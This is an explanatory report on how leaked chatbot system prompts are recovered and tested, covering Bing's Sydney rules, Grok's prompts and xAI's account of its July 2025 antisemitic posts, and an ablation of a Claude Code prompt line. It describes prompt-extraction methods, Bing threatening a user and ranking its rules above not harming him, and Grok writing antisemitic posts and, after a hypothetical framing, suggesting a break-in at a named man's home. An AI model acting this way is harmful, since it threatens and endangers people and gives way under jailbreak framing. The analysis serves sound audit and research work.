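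Willison then added two updates to his post. In the first, he said the cause might be a display fault. Grok's prompt apparently contained XML markup tags that the chat window failed to show correctly. Another user had asked Heavy to write the tags in a different form and received text beginning "You are Grok". A display fault would explain why Heavy sometimes started to print its prompt and then broke off, though it less obviously explains a flat refusal.

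The second update also cast doubt on the recovered text, because Heavy might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Its reply had taken five minutes, plenty of time to search, and Heavy didn't show users how it reached an answer. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell for sure.

The "Yes" was almost worthless as evidence. Heavy might have said yes whether or not the prompt contained a secrecy instruction, because the user's question had supplied that explanation and models often agree with what users suggest. It would have been better to ask an open question repeatedly, in new conversations.

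### Checks that strengthen a recovered text

Several checks can make a recovered text more credible, and they work best together because each deals with a different way of being wrong.

| Check | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request in fresh sessions | A one-off invention, or text carried over from earlier in the conversation | Text memorised in training, or a web copy found every time |
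| Use independent routes | Text that one request's wording suggested to the model | Memorised or retrieved text |
| Block web search, or get the text before anyone publishes it | A copy from the web | Invented or memorised text |
| Predict behaviour that nobody has yet tested | An invention, or an old version no longer in use | Different wording with the same effect |
| Get the company's confirmation | An invention | Missing parts, and changes made before or since |

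The Bing text meets most of these criteria. Liu said on 9 February that although a date in the output was "weird", the chatbot "seems to consistently recite similar text". Von Hagen used a very different method, but small details in his text match Liu's. The extract from Liu's text that Willison (2023) posted on 9 February includes a statement that Sydney will not change its rules "(such as using #)", and von Hagen's version contains the same puzzling parenthesis, which the chatbot is unlikely to have invented twice.

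They could agree if the model had memorised the document during training, in which case the text would be a real Microsoft document but not necessarily the prompt in use. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* argued against this. He had reproduced the text many times without Bing searching the web, and it had changed when Microsoft updated the service. Memorised text would not change unless Microsoft also replaced or retrained the model.

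Nobody seems to have systematically tested whether the leaked rules predicted Bing's behaviour. A good test needs an arbitrary rule, since most chatbots try to be "informative" whatever their prompts say. The limit of three searches per turn would have worked. Bing displayed its searches as it made them, so a tester could have asked questions that needed five or six searches and counted how many it made. Even if Bing had stopped at three, the software might have imposed the limit instead of the prompt. Researchers have also developed statistical tests of whether a chatbot is using a prompt whose text is already known.

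Microsoft's confirmation made such tests less necessary. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work published that April, also gives some indirect support for the leaked text. It calls the hidden instructions the "metaprompt" and says they might include a line such as "communicate in the user's language of choice". The leaked rules include a similar line, which says that Sydney can "communicate fluently in the user's language of choice". By comparison, nobody reported a second route to the text that Zeynep Tufekci got from Grok in May 2025, and xAI did not confirm it.

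The leaked list was probably not the whole prompt, and Roulston did not say it was. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, first called the leaks fake in the LessWrong discussion, then concluded that they were "not 100% real or 100% complete". He pointed out that some leaked material described commands for updating or deleting things, which the chatbot was unlikely to have. He also said a Microsoft manager had disclosed that the leaks left out sample conversations, which developers put in a prompt to show a model how to respond. Another participant then reported extracting one such conversation.

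Microsoft confirmed that the list of rules was real, and the evidence was fairly strong even without that confirmation. The extra material that users extracted, such as the supposed commands, has much weaker support. Microsoft also kept adjusting the list, so a copy from 8 or 9 February may differ from what the model received a week later, when the most famous conversations became public.

### Comparing the rules with the behaviour

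Willison reproduces one hostile conversation from 12 February, in which a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that it had not yet come out, insisted that the year was 2022, and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Later it told the user "You have not been a good user" and demanded an apology or a fresh start. When another user pointed out that it could not remember earlier conversations, Bing wrote that it felt sad and scared, and asked "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" When von Hagen asked about himself, Bing replied that its rules were "more important than not harming you" and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

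The best-known exchange was with the columnist Kevin Roose, who described it in The New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Over about two hours, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to break its rules and become human. It also declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

Some of this content clearly resembles the leaked text. It includes the name Sydney and the idea of rules that a user might try to change, and Bing's reply to von Hagen repeated the phrase "confidential and permanent". The prompt, or a copy of it on the web, therefore probably supplied some of the subject matter.

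The tone is much harder to trace to the leaked instructions. The secrecy rule requires the chatbot to decline requests to reveal them, but doesn't suggest threatening the user. No rule mentions love, loneliness or fear, and several work against the tone by calling for positive responses that avoid controversy.

Willison suggested, at least half in jest, that the line asking for "interesting, entertaining and engaging" responses might explain everything. A later incident with Grok lends the idea some support. After testing parts of Grok's prompt in July 2025, xAI blamed three lines for that month's antisemitic replies, and one of them included the words "keep it engaging". But Grok was a different model with a different prompt, and the sentence in Bing's prompt also asked for "positive" responses, which the model failed to give when it scolded a user over the date.

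### Long sessions, earlier tests and training

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* attributed the problems to long conversations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, it said, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (a turn is one question and one reply). *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that most people found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

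This is plausible, because the effective prompt includes the recent conversation. As a session grows, the operator's rules make up less of that text and the model's own earlier replies make up more. Once one of those replies is hostile or lovesick, another like it is a natural continuation. Roose's conversation fits this account well. An essay reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, makes a related comparison with improvised theatre, where each actor accepts the other's premise and builds on it.

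Other conversations don't fit that explanation well. Von Hagen's threatening reply began "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting its rules reserve for the start of a conversation, so it was probably the first reply of its session. In the argument about *Avatar*, Bing told the user "You are wasting my time and yours" by the eighth message Willison quotes, though he gives only highlights and may have skipped some. Bing wasn't reflecting that user's tone either, since the user was stubborn but polite and at one point asked how to help Bing believe them.

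Web search may explain von Hagen's case better than length does. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, could not reproduce other people's strange conversations by reusing their messages, but he succeeded when he asked Bing about von Hagen. That question would have led Bing to posts about someone extracting its secret rules, and the software would have added those posts to the effective prompt. The model may then have produced the threats by continuing a text that presented von Hagen as an attacker. If so, the leak partly caused the behaviour that people were trying to use it to explain.

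The new limit on session length might have been a rough test of Microsoft's explanation, but the company changed other things at about the same time. Microsoft said it had "updated the service several times" in response to users (Fortune, 2023). Mollman (2023) found in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Bing now ended the conversation when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. If the disturbing replies became rarer after 17 February, any of these changes could have been responsible.

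Mollman also describes evidence that the behaviour predated the launch. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it allegedly answered "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", which is hard to reconcile with Gupta's post.

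If Gupta's account is accurate, the behaviour appeared eleven weeks before the February launch, so no prompt edit made for the launch can have started it. The prompt could still have contributed, because the November chatbot may have had similar instructions, but nobody outside Microsoft seems to have a copy of them. It's also unclear which model Gupta was talking to.

The remaining explanation is that Bing was trained differently from ChatGPT, which had been public since the end of November without producing anything like the range of odd conversations that Bing produced in days. Willison noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's choices among a model's answers supply the reward. Bing's long list of rules made him wonder whether Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions instead. Branwen went further,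 proposing that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, that had been hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues without RLHF.

Branwen later declared his theory confirmed, but only part of it was. Microsoft has said that the new Bing used GPT-4, as he had theorized. His claim that the model lacked RLHF rested partly on a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. The report supports the view that the model was undertrained, but it doesn't show which step was missing. The comparison with ChatGPT also lends his claim some support, but the two products had different prompts, and only Bing searched the web.

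On the available evidence, the most convincing explanation for the tone is that the model was weakly trained and that long conversations and search results helped bring the tone out. The leaked rules probably contributed the name and some of the vocabulary, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they did more. Such an experiment would have run the same conversations many times with the full prompt, without the line about being engaging, and with no rules at all, then compared how often the replies turned hostile. Microsoft could have done this, but outsiders could not, because they could not remove lines from Bing's prompt. In its April 2023 account, Microsoft described a system that simulated conversations with Bing and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones, and said it updated its measurements whenever the product changed. It did not report what happened to the hostile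 replies when the prompt changed.

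## Testing which lines of a prompt cause the behaviour

Investigators can find out which lines of a faulty prompt cause the behaviour by ablation, removing one line at a time, if they can edit the prompt and run the same model on it. Anthropic did this with Claude Code in April 2026, and xAI reported doing it after Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025. Outsiders have run coarser tests on Grok, using prompts that xAI published.

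### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Save the effective prompts from the incident, including any threads and search results.
2. Define the bad behaviour and how to score it before generating anything. Two people will apply "rude" differently, but they will mostly agree on "insults a person or group named in the thread".
3. Regenerate the replies with the full prompt, the same version of the model and the same settings. If the failure doesn't return, the saved text is missing something or the model has changed, and there is no point in removing lines yet.
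4. Remove one line, leave everything else alone, and generate just as many replies to the same posts.
5. Put that line back and repeat the process with the next one.
6. Add the suspect line to a clean prompt, such as the last version before the incident, and check whether the failure appears.

Removing a line shows whether the failure depends on it. Adding it to the old prompt shows whether it can cause the failure without the other recent changes. The results may differ. For example, "Match the tone of the thread" might lead to insults only if another new line permits strong language. Removing the tone instruction would then stop the insults, but adding it alone to the old prompt would not cause them.

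It is best to save the effective prompts at the time, because they can be hard to rebuild later. *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), an archive that the software company Piebald extracts from each release of Claude Code, lists more than 110 separate pieces of text. Claude Code includes many of them only under certain settings and fills in details such as tool names. Someone who combined the wrong pieces would be testing a prompt that no user had received.

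The choice of score also limits what a test can find. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu told Willison (2026) that people dislike it when Claude Code says it's time to go to sleep, or when it finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. An evaluation that only checks whether finished code works could miss both behaviours, so her team is building separate evaluations for them. The person or second model scoring the replies should not be told which version of the prompt produced each one.

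Asking the model which line caused the behaviour is no substitute for testing the lines. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials, and Gemini did so in all 10. When shown the edit in a separate query and asked whether it would change the answer, both models answered no. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a failure. Across the whole benchmark, the models showed some skill at predicting their own behaviour, but far too little to replace counting actual replies.

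### Counting the failures

The effect of a line is the difference between two failure rates:

> effect of a line = failure rate with the full prompt − failure rate without that line

A positive effect means that the line made the failure more common. A negative one means that the line was helping to prevent it.

Suppose that Quill, the invented ferry bot, has started insulting people. Its operator suspects line A, "Match the tone of the thread", and also tests line B, "Answer the post in at most two sentences". For each version of the prompt, the operator generates 400 independent replies and counts the insults. All of these numbers are invented:

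| Version | Failures in 400 | Failure rate | Effect of the missing line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 60 | 15% | – | – |
| Without line A | 20 | 5% | 10 points | 5.9 to 14.1 |
| Without line B | 54 | 13.5% | 1.5 points | −3.3 to 6.3 |

Repeating the experiment would give slightly different counts, so each difference has a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the counts reasonably well. For line A, the standard error (the typical chance variation in the difference) is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400, or about 2.1 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.1 points on either side of the 10-point difference.

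Line A clearly makes the insults more common, but it isn't the whole cause, since 5 percent of replies are still insulting without it. Line B may have no effect, because its interval includes zero. It could also account for 6 of the 15 points, so the test doesn't show that it is harmless. If the measured difference stayed at 1.5 points, the operator would need about 4,200 replies per version before the interval excluded zero.

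Suppose the operator rewrites the prompt and gets no insults in 400 replies. If the true failure rate were 0.75 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of that result, so the test can't rule out a rate of about that size with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a bot that posts 100,000 replies a day would post 750 insults a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean replies, so the operator would need some 30,000 replies without a failure to show that the bot would post no more than about 10 insults a day.

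These calculations assume that the replies are independent, ideally because each one answers a different post. Twenty replies to each of 20 posts would also make 400, but three unusually provocative posts could then dominate the result. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, shows how much this can matter. It reports an increase of 0.198 in a score, with an interval from 0.152 to 0.242 when the calculation treated every test item as separate. When the calculation grouped the items by persona, the interval was about one and a half times as wide, from 0.130 to 0.264.

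Testing many lines can produce false positives. Bing Chat's leaked prompt had about forty rules. If an investigator tested forty lines that did nothing, about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. The investigator should therefore retest any line whose interval excludes zero, using fresh replies. Generating extra replies with the full prompt also helps, because every line's effect is measured against the full prompt's failure rate. If bad luck added 10 of Quill's 60 failures, every line would look 2.5 points worse than it was.

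### Deleting a line or replacing it

Deleting a suspected line is the simplest choice, and it tests the fix a company would most likely make. But it shortens the prompt and can change the meaning of what remains, for example if the next line begins "Otherwise". Replacing the line avoids these problems if the new text is neutral.

*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) used four variants to test whether an instruction buried in a document was necessary for a given output. One deleted the instruction, and another replaced it with a sentence describing itself as "background context only". The other two turned it into an optional suggestion and a related note that set no requirements. A neutral replacement is hard to write. The "background" sentence also tells the model not to treat it as a requirement, and a model might apply that to nearby lines. For Quill, a plain fact such as "The harbour has three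 piers" would probably be safer.

Rewording alone can have large effects. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested prompts that asked models to act as participants in behavioural experiments. Three wordings with the same information produced scores that differed by 1.3 to 13.3 points, depending on the model and the experiment. These rewordings changed every part of the prompt, so replacing a single sentence should usually have a smaller effect. Still, the largest difference, 13.3 points, is greater than the effect of line A.

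Removing ordinary text also has effects. In *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), deleting the part of a prompt that assigned the model a role lowered its score by an average of 0.029 across five datasets, and deleting the instructions on response format lowered it by 0.035. An investigator can allow for this by also removing an unrelated line of similar length and measuring how much the failure rate changes. The result is fairly secure if deleting the suspect line and replacing it have about the same effect, and removing the unrelated line has a much smaller one.

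### Lines that work together

Testing lines one at a time can mislead when the lines interact. If two lines both encourage Quill to be rude, the insults continue when either is removed, so each line appears to have almost no effect. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, saw something similar when they gave models descriptions of real people and asked them to answer survey questions as those people. When they withheld the most influential attribute in the description, the second most influential took over for 13 of the 15 questions. If the failure instead requires both lines, removing either one stops it, so each seems to account for all of it. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five instruction components and found so many interactions that it concluded that choosing components one at a time is unreliable.

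Testing combinations of lines can show which ones cause the behaviour, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra line, and ten lines already have 1,024. A company can often narrow the search to the lines it changed most recently. *Knowing the Store* describes a system in which three things had changed at once, two in the prompt and one in the index that the system read. Testing the changes in combination showed that the index accounted for the increase of 0.198. The prompt changes had effects of 0.013 and −0.019, and both intervals included zero. Without that test, someone could easily have credited the new prompt with the improvement.

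For longer prompts, *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how to calculate a Shapley value, the average difference a component makes across all the prompts that could include it. This is a fairer measure than a single deletion but requires generating many more replies. Single deletions are sometimes good enough. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared the methods for choosing which agent's prompt to improve in a system of several AI agents. It found that the results of the one-at-a-time method tracked the Shapley values, and that the method used 79 percent fewer tokens.

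### Claude Code in April 2026

The line in Claude Code's system prompt that set a length limit passed weeks of testing before it reached users. Anthropic found the harm only when it ran more ablations on a wider set of evaluations.

Anthropic added the line in preparation for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. According to the company, writing at length made the model better at hard problems but also used more tokens. The company tried to reduce the length through training, through changes to how the product displays the model's thinking, and through the system prompt. One addition to the prompt instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". (A tool call is a step in which the model does something, such as opening a file or running a program.) The addition also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

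Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists the model under Claude Code version 2.1.111, with the same date.

By then Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code for over a month. It removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April, in version 2.1.116.

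Anthropic did not explain why a limit on text would make code worse. One likely reason is that the model uses the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what to do next. Each step is based on the text the model has already received and produced, so shorter notes give it less information for the next step.

Two other faults, neither of them in the prompt, made the decline harder to understand:

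| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour idle | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful and repetitive, with odd choices of tools |
| Length-limit line | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

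The faults reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The prompt line explains only a small part of the episode, because it was live for four days out of nearly seven weeks and can't have caused any complaint made before 16 April.

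The dates would also have given outsiders a baseline, because none of the three faults was live between 10 and 16 April. The length-limit line was the only one of the three to arrive on 16 April, so if someone kept using Opus 4.6 and their results got worse after that date, this would point towards the prompt. A drop would be harder to attribute for someone who switched to Opus 4.7 that day, because the model and the prompt changed together.

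The evidence that the line did harm is good but weaker than it first appears. Anthropic didn't say which evaluation fell, how many it ran, how many tasks each contained, or whether "3%" means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. The number of evaluations matters because, across 20 independent ones, even a harmless line would have about a 40 percent chance of causing an apparently significant drop in at least one by luck. But the drop appeared for two models, which makes luck a less likely explanation, and Anthropic has little incentive to blame its own edit if the evidence is weak.

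The drop was small, which helps explain why earlier tests could miss it. If a model normally passes an evaluation 80 percent of the time, a measured fall of 3 points would need roughly 1,400 attempts with each version before the confidence interval excluded zero. Comparing results task by task could reduce that number by making the test more precise.

The effect of the line by itself is also unclear. Anthropic wrote that it hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes" but didn't identify those changes or report adding the line to a clean prompt. Anthropic wrote in one place that it reversed the instruction and in another that it reversed "the prompt". It gave no score from after the reversal.

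Outsiders could more easily test Claude Code's prompt than Bing Chat's or Grok's, because its text is inside a program that runs on the user's computer. Piebald describes a tool called tweakcc that lets users edit individual pieces of the prompt in their own installation. Someone with enough coding tasks and the money to run them should have been able to repeat Anthropic's ablation.

The outside evidence was less direct. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Records like these can confirm that behaviour changed, but several faults could produce the same shift.

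InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that instructions about verbosity were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user was probably referring to a different line, because the complaint was about the words "short and concise", which don't appear in the instruction Anthropic quoted. On 17 April, Piebald's archive already listed a separate 16-token instruction for "short and concise responses". The user had written a script to counter five suspected weaknesses at once. InfoQ took the improvement that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script couldn't show which of the five changes helped.

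Anthropic has since tightened its controls on prompt changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company also deleted over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", while older models kept the full version. An ablation result therefore applies only to the model tested, and a line that matters for one model may do nothing for the next. The claim of no measurable loss also depends on what the evaluations can detect, as it did in April. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt edit improved the output, Wu said "We don't have complete confidence".

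### Replaying Grok's old prompts

In 2025 The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok's system prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They ran the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The analysis covered thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025), a public radio station.

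Supplying old prompts to a model through an API has an advantage over comparing old screenshots because, as long as the model stays the same, differences between the answers should come from the prompts or from chance. It also lets people study a prompt after the company has withdrawn it.

Grok's answers changed a good deal from one prompt to the next. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said with the 16 May prompt that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which told it to be willing to give "politically incorrect" answers, it said that the evidence linked the left to more violent incidents. The prompt had changed again by 11 July. According to the overall result for that date, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had pushed the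 answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The number of answers that moved in each direction gives only modest support for an overall shift to the right. If 22 answers had moved right and 14 had moved left, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four even if each direction were equally likely. The pattern by subject is more informative, because chance alone would be unlikely to move answers on economic questions one way and answers on social questions the other. This pattern suggests that the prompts did change Grok's politics, but without the uniform shift that an instruction to move right would be meant to produce.

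The test compared whole prompts, so it can't show which line was responsible. The phrase "politically incorrect" is an obvious candidate. After the antisemitic replies in early July, xAI withdrew that prompt, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update afterwards moved the answers sharply to the left before a later one reversed the shift. This was not a clean reversal test, because xAI did not simply put the old wording back. According to The Decoder, xAI used the prompt of 11 July to tell Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. The instruction permitting politically incorrect answers returned only on 15 July, so the second move to the right began under different wording. To separate the effects of the two instructions, the reporters would have had to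 add each one alone to the May prompt.

The reporters also tried "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that lacks xAI's editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Using this version amounts to removing all of the instructions at once, so the difference is good evidence that they affected the answers. The Decoder concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices, but the experiment can't show whether xAI's staff intended it.

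The API tests also did not recreate the threads and retrieved posts that the bot on X received, and xAI may have been running a different model in May from the one the reporters tested later. Their results are best read as showing how each prompt affected answers to survey questions asked in isolation.

### Detecting an altered prompt from its answers

Unlike the Times, which had the text of each prompt, an auditor often has only the chatbot's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect ideological changes from the answers alone. They adapted Prompt Detective, an existing statistical test for whether a chatbot is using a known prompt.

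The auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions several times, then does the same at a later date. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the embeddings in each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. Next, it randomly shuffles the answers to each question between the two batches and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce batches at least as dissimilar as the original two, the software reports a change.

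To see whether this works, Kröger and Barkett wrote neutral system prompts and added a sentence to each. Some of the sentences assigned the model a religious or secular worldview. Others made it sympathetic to a political controversy or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the Moon landing was staged, and told it not to mention this openly. The questions were general ones about religion or politics, so the model never had to discuss the Moon landing. The researchers also compared batches in which the prompt had not changed, to count false alarms. For the experiments with short prompts, the table adds together the results for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4:

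| Change to the prompt | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Worldview added to a short prompt | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Sympathy for a controversy added to a short prompt | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's published prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The test clearly detects one added sentence in a short prompt, even when the model has instructions to be discreet. It also succeeded in all 37 Grok trials, but these all used the same altered prompt, which the researchers had written by hand. The test can therefore reliably distinguish that prompt from the unaltered one on five chosen questions, but it might do worse with a different edit. Even for this edit, 37 successes are compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 8 percent.

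The alteration was also heavy. It added a line asking for answers that fit traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and inserted similar language into four existing lines on subjects ranging from political questions to the choice of sources. One of the test questions was about religious expression in public institutions. A company that wanted to influence its users quietly could change much less. Testing each of the five edits separately would have been a more demanding test, and would also have shown which edits affected the answers most.

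A positive result means only that the answers changed. It doesn't identify which line caused the change or which political direction the answers moved in. The change may not even be political, since typing errors in a system prompt can also trigger the test. A model update could presumably trigger it too, though the experiments covered only prompt changes. At a 5 percent threshold, someone who checked 20 topics every day would expect about one false alarm a day unless they made the test stricter. The method is therefore most useful for deciding when to start an investigation and save evidence.

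Kröger and Barkett had a real biased prompt in mind, the Grok edit of May 2025, but they couldn't test it because xAI had never released the text.

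## Judging a company's account: Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the Grok bot on X praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and wrote violent sexual posts about a named man. Four days later, xAI published eleven lines of text that it said had entered the bot's prompt by accident, and named three of them as the cause. After Grok's previous public failure, in May, the company had not released the wording it blamed.

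By then many people had blamed a different line, which xAI had added to its public prompt two days before the antisemitic replies. xAI's account fits the dates better, but most of the evidence for it is still not public.

### From the public edit to the explanation

The timeline below converts all times to Pacific time. xAI (2025) gives the times of the code update and the shutdown. The Verge's 7 July article, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, covers the weekend before. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) records the first public responses, and *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* dates the removal of the public line. The early replies come from 80,000 Hours' video *MechaHitler*, which reconstructs the day from posts on X.

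| Pacific time, July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Weekend of 5–6 | Grok repeats a stereotype about Jewish executives in Hollywood |
| Sunday 6, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to its published prompt |
| Monday 7, about 11 p.m. | xAI updates code upstream of the bot |
| Night of 7–8 (Tuesday morning in Poland) | Polish users get obscene replies |
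| Tuesday 8, 8 a.m. | Posts by a troll account called Cindy Steinberg set off the antisemitic replies |
| Tuesday 8, about 3 p.m. | The Grok account calls its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" |
| Tuesday 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot |
| Tuesday 8, about 4 p.m. | The Grok account says xAI is removing posts and blocking hate speech |
| Tuesday 8, late | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from its published prompt |
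| Wednesday 9 | Musk says that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Saturday 12 | xAI publishes its explanation |

Grok's Polish replies give outsiders a rough check on the start time xAI gave, a check they didn't have in May. That time, 11 p.m. Monday in California, was 8 a.m. Tuesday in Warsaw. 80,000 Hours found that on Monday Grok had answered Polish users' political questions neutrally and had not joined in when users became provocative. On Tuesday morning it agreed with a user about a politician in obscene terms. One pair of examples can't establish the hour, but the change came on the morning that fits xAI's account, well before most Americans were awake to provoke the bot.

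Retellings have again added a person to blame. 80,000 Hours describes an unnamed engineer performing "an unintended action on the live code", but xAI said in its statement that the update triggered the unintended action, and didn't mention an engineer.

### What the bot posted

The Steinberg account, which used a Jewish-sounding surname and stolen pictures, celebrated the deaths of children in that week's Texas floods. When users tagged Grok, it condemned the posts and then treated the surname as an explanation for them, using a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Czopek reports that in a follow-up it endorsed measures like those of the Holocaust.

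Screenshots spread, and more people tried to get Grok to say worse things. Grok denied the Holocaust's death toll and joined in when users took turns spelling out offensive words. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", which comes from a video game, after a user brought it up. *No Grok No*, a commentary written before xAI's explanation, calls it a bit of a stretch to say Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler.

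Other users asked for violent posts about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. Grok refused at first but complied after they framed the request as hypothetical, and it eventually suggested how someone might break into his home. Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting its president, according to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025).

Grok was not consistent. Early in the day it praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster in answer to a follow-up. People mostly shared the first kind of reply, so the surviving screenshots can't show how common it was. Screenshots can also mislead by leaving out part of the prompt. *No Grok No* points out that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

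Grok's own earlier posts may also have contributed to the later replies. Grok can search X while composing an answer, so by the afternoon it could have been finding its Hitler posts and using them as a guide to how Grok talks. 80,000 Hours suggests this but can't confirm it, because outsiders don't know what Grok retrieved.

### The explanation, step by step

xAI's causal claim has four steps:

1. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated a piece of code that runs before the language model receives its text. The model itself was not part of this update.
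2. The update had an unintended effect, which was to append a set of deprecated instructions to the bot's prompt. Deprecated instructions are ones that a company has withdrawn from use but not necessarily deleted.
3. Three of these instructions led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to fit in with the posts it was answering.
4. In threads that contained hateful posts, Grok therefore reinforced the hatred when it should have declined or answered responsibly.

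The company called these the three operative lines:

- The first told Grok to tell it like it is and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

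None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race, and neither do the other eight. The antisemitic content must have come from somewhere else, such as the thread, the posts Grok retrieved or the model's training. But the lines could make Grok more willing to use it. The second line is much like Quill's "Match the tone of the thread".

The obscene replies in Polish are good evidence for the company's claim that Grok had instructions to copy the tone of the person addressing it. Those instructions would explain the swearing better than a shift toward far-right views would, because the replies were about a Polish politician and had nothing to do with American politics or Jews.

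xAI said that it found the operative lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". The method is the right one, but the company reported only its conclusion. It didn't say how many replies it generated, how it decided which ones were bad, or how often the failure occurred with and without each line. Anthropic's report on Claude Code was thin, but it did at least give the size of the drop.

xAI published the lines that the software appended to the prompt, but not the rest of the prompt. It also didn't publish the test posts or say which version of the model it tested. The company later checked its fix on simulations of the threads that had triggered bad replies, so it evidently had enough data to rebuild some of them.

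xAI also did not explain how the three lines worked together. "Keep it engaging" may have no effect unless Grok also has permission to offend, but xAI reported no results for the lines in combination, or for a prompt that contained these three without the other eight.
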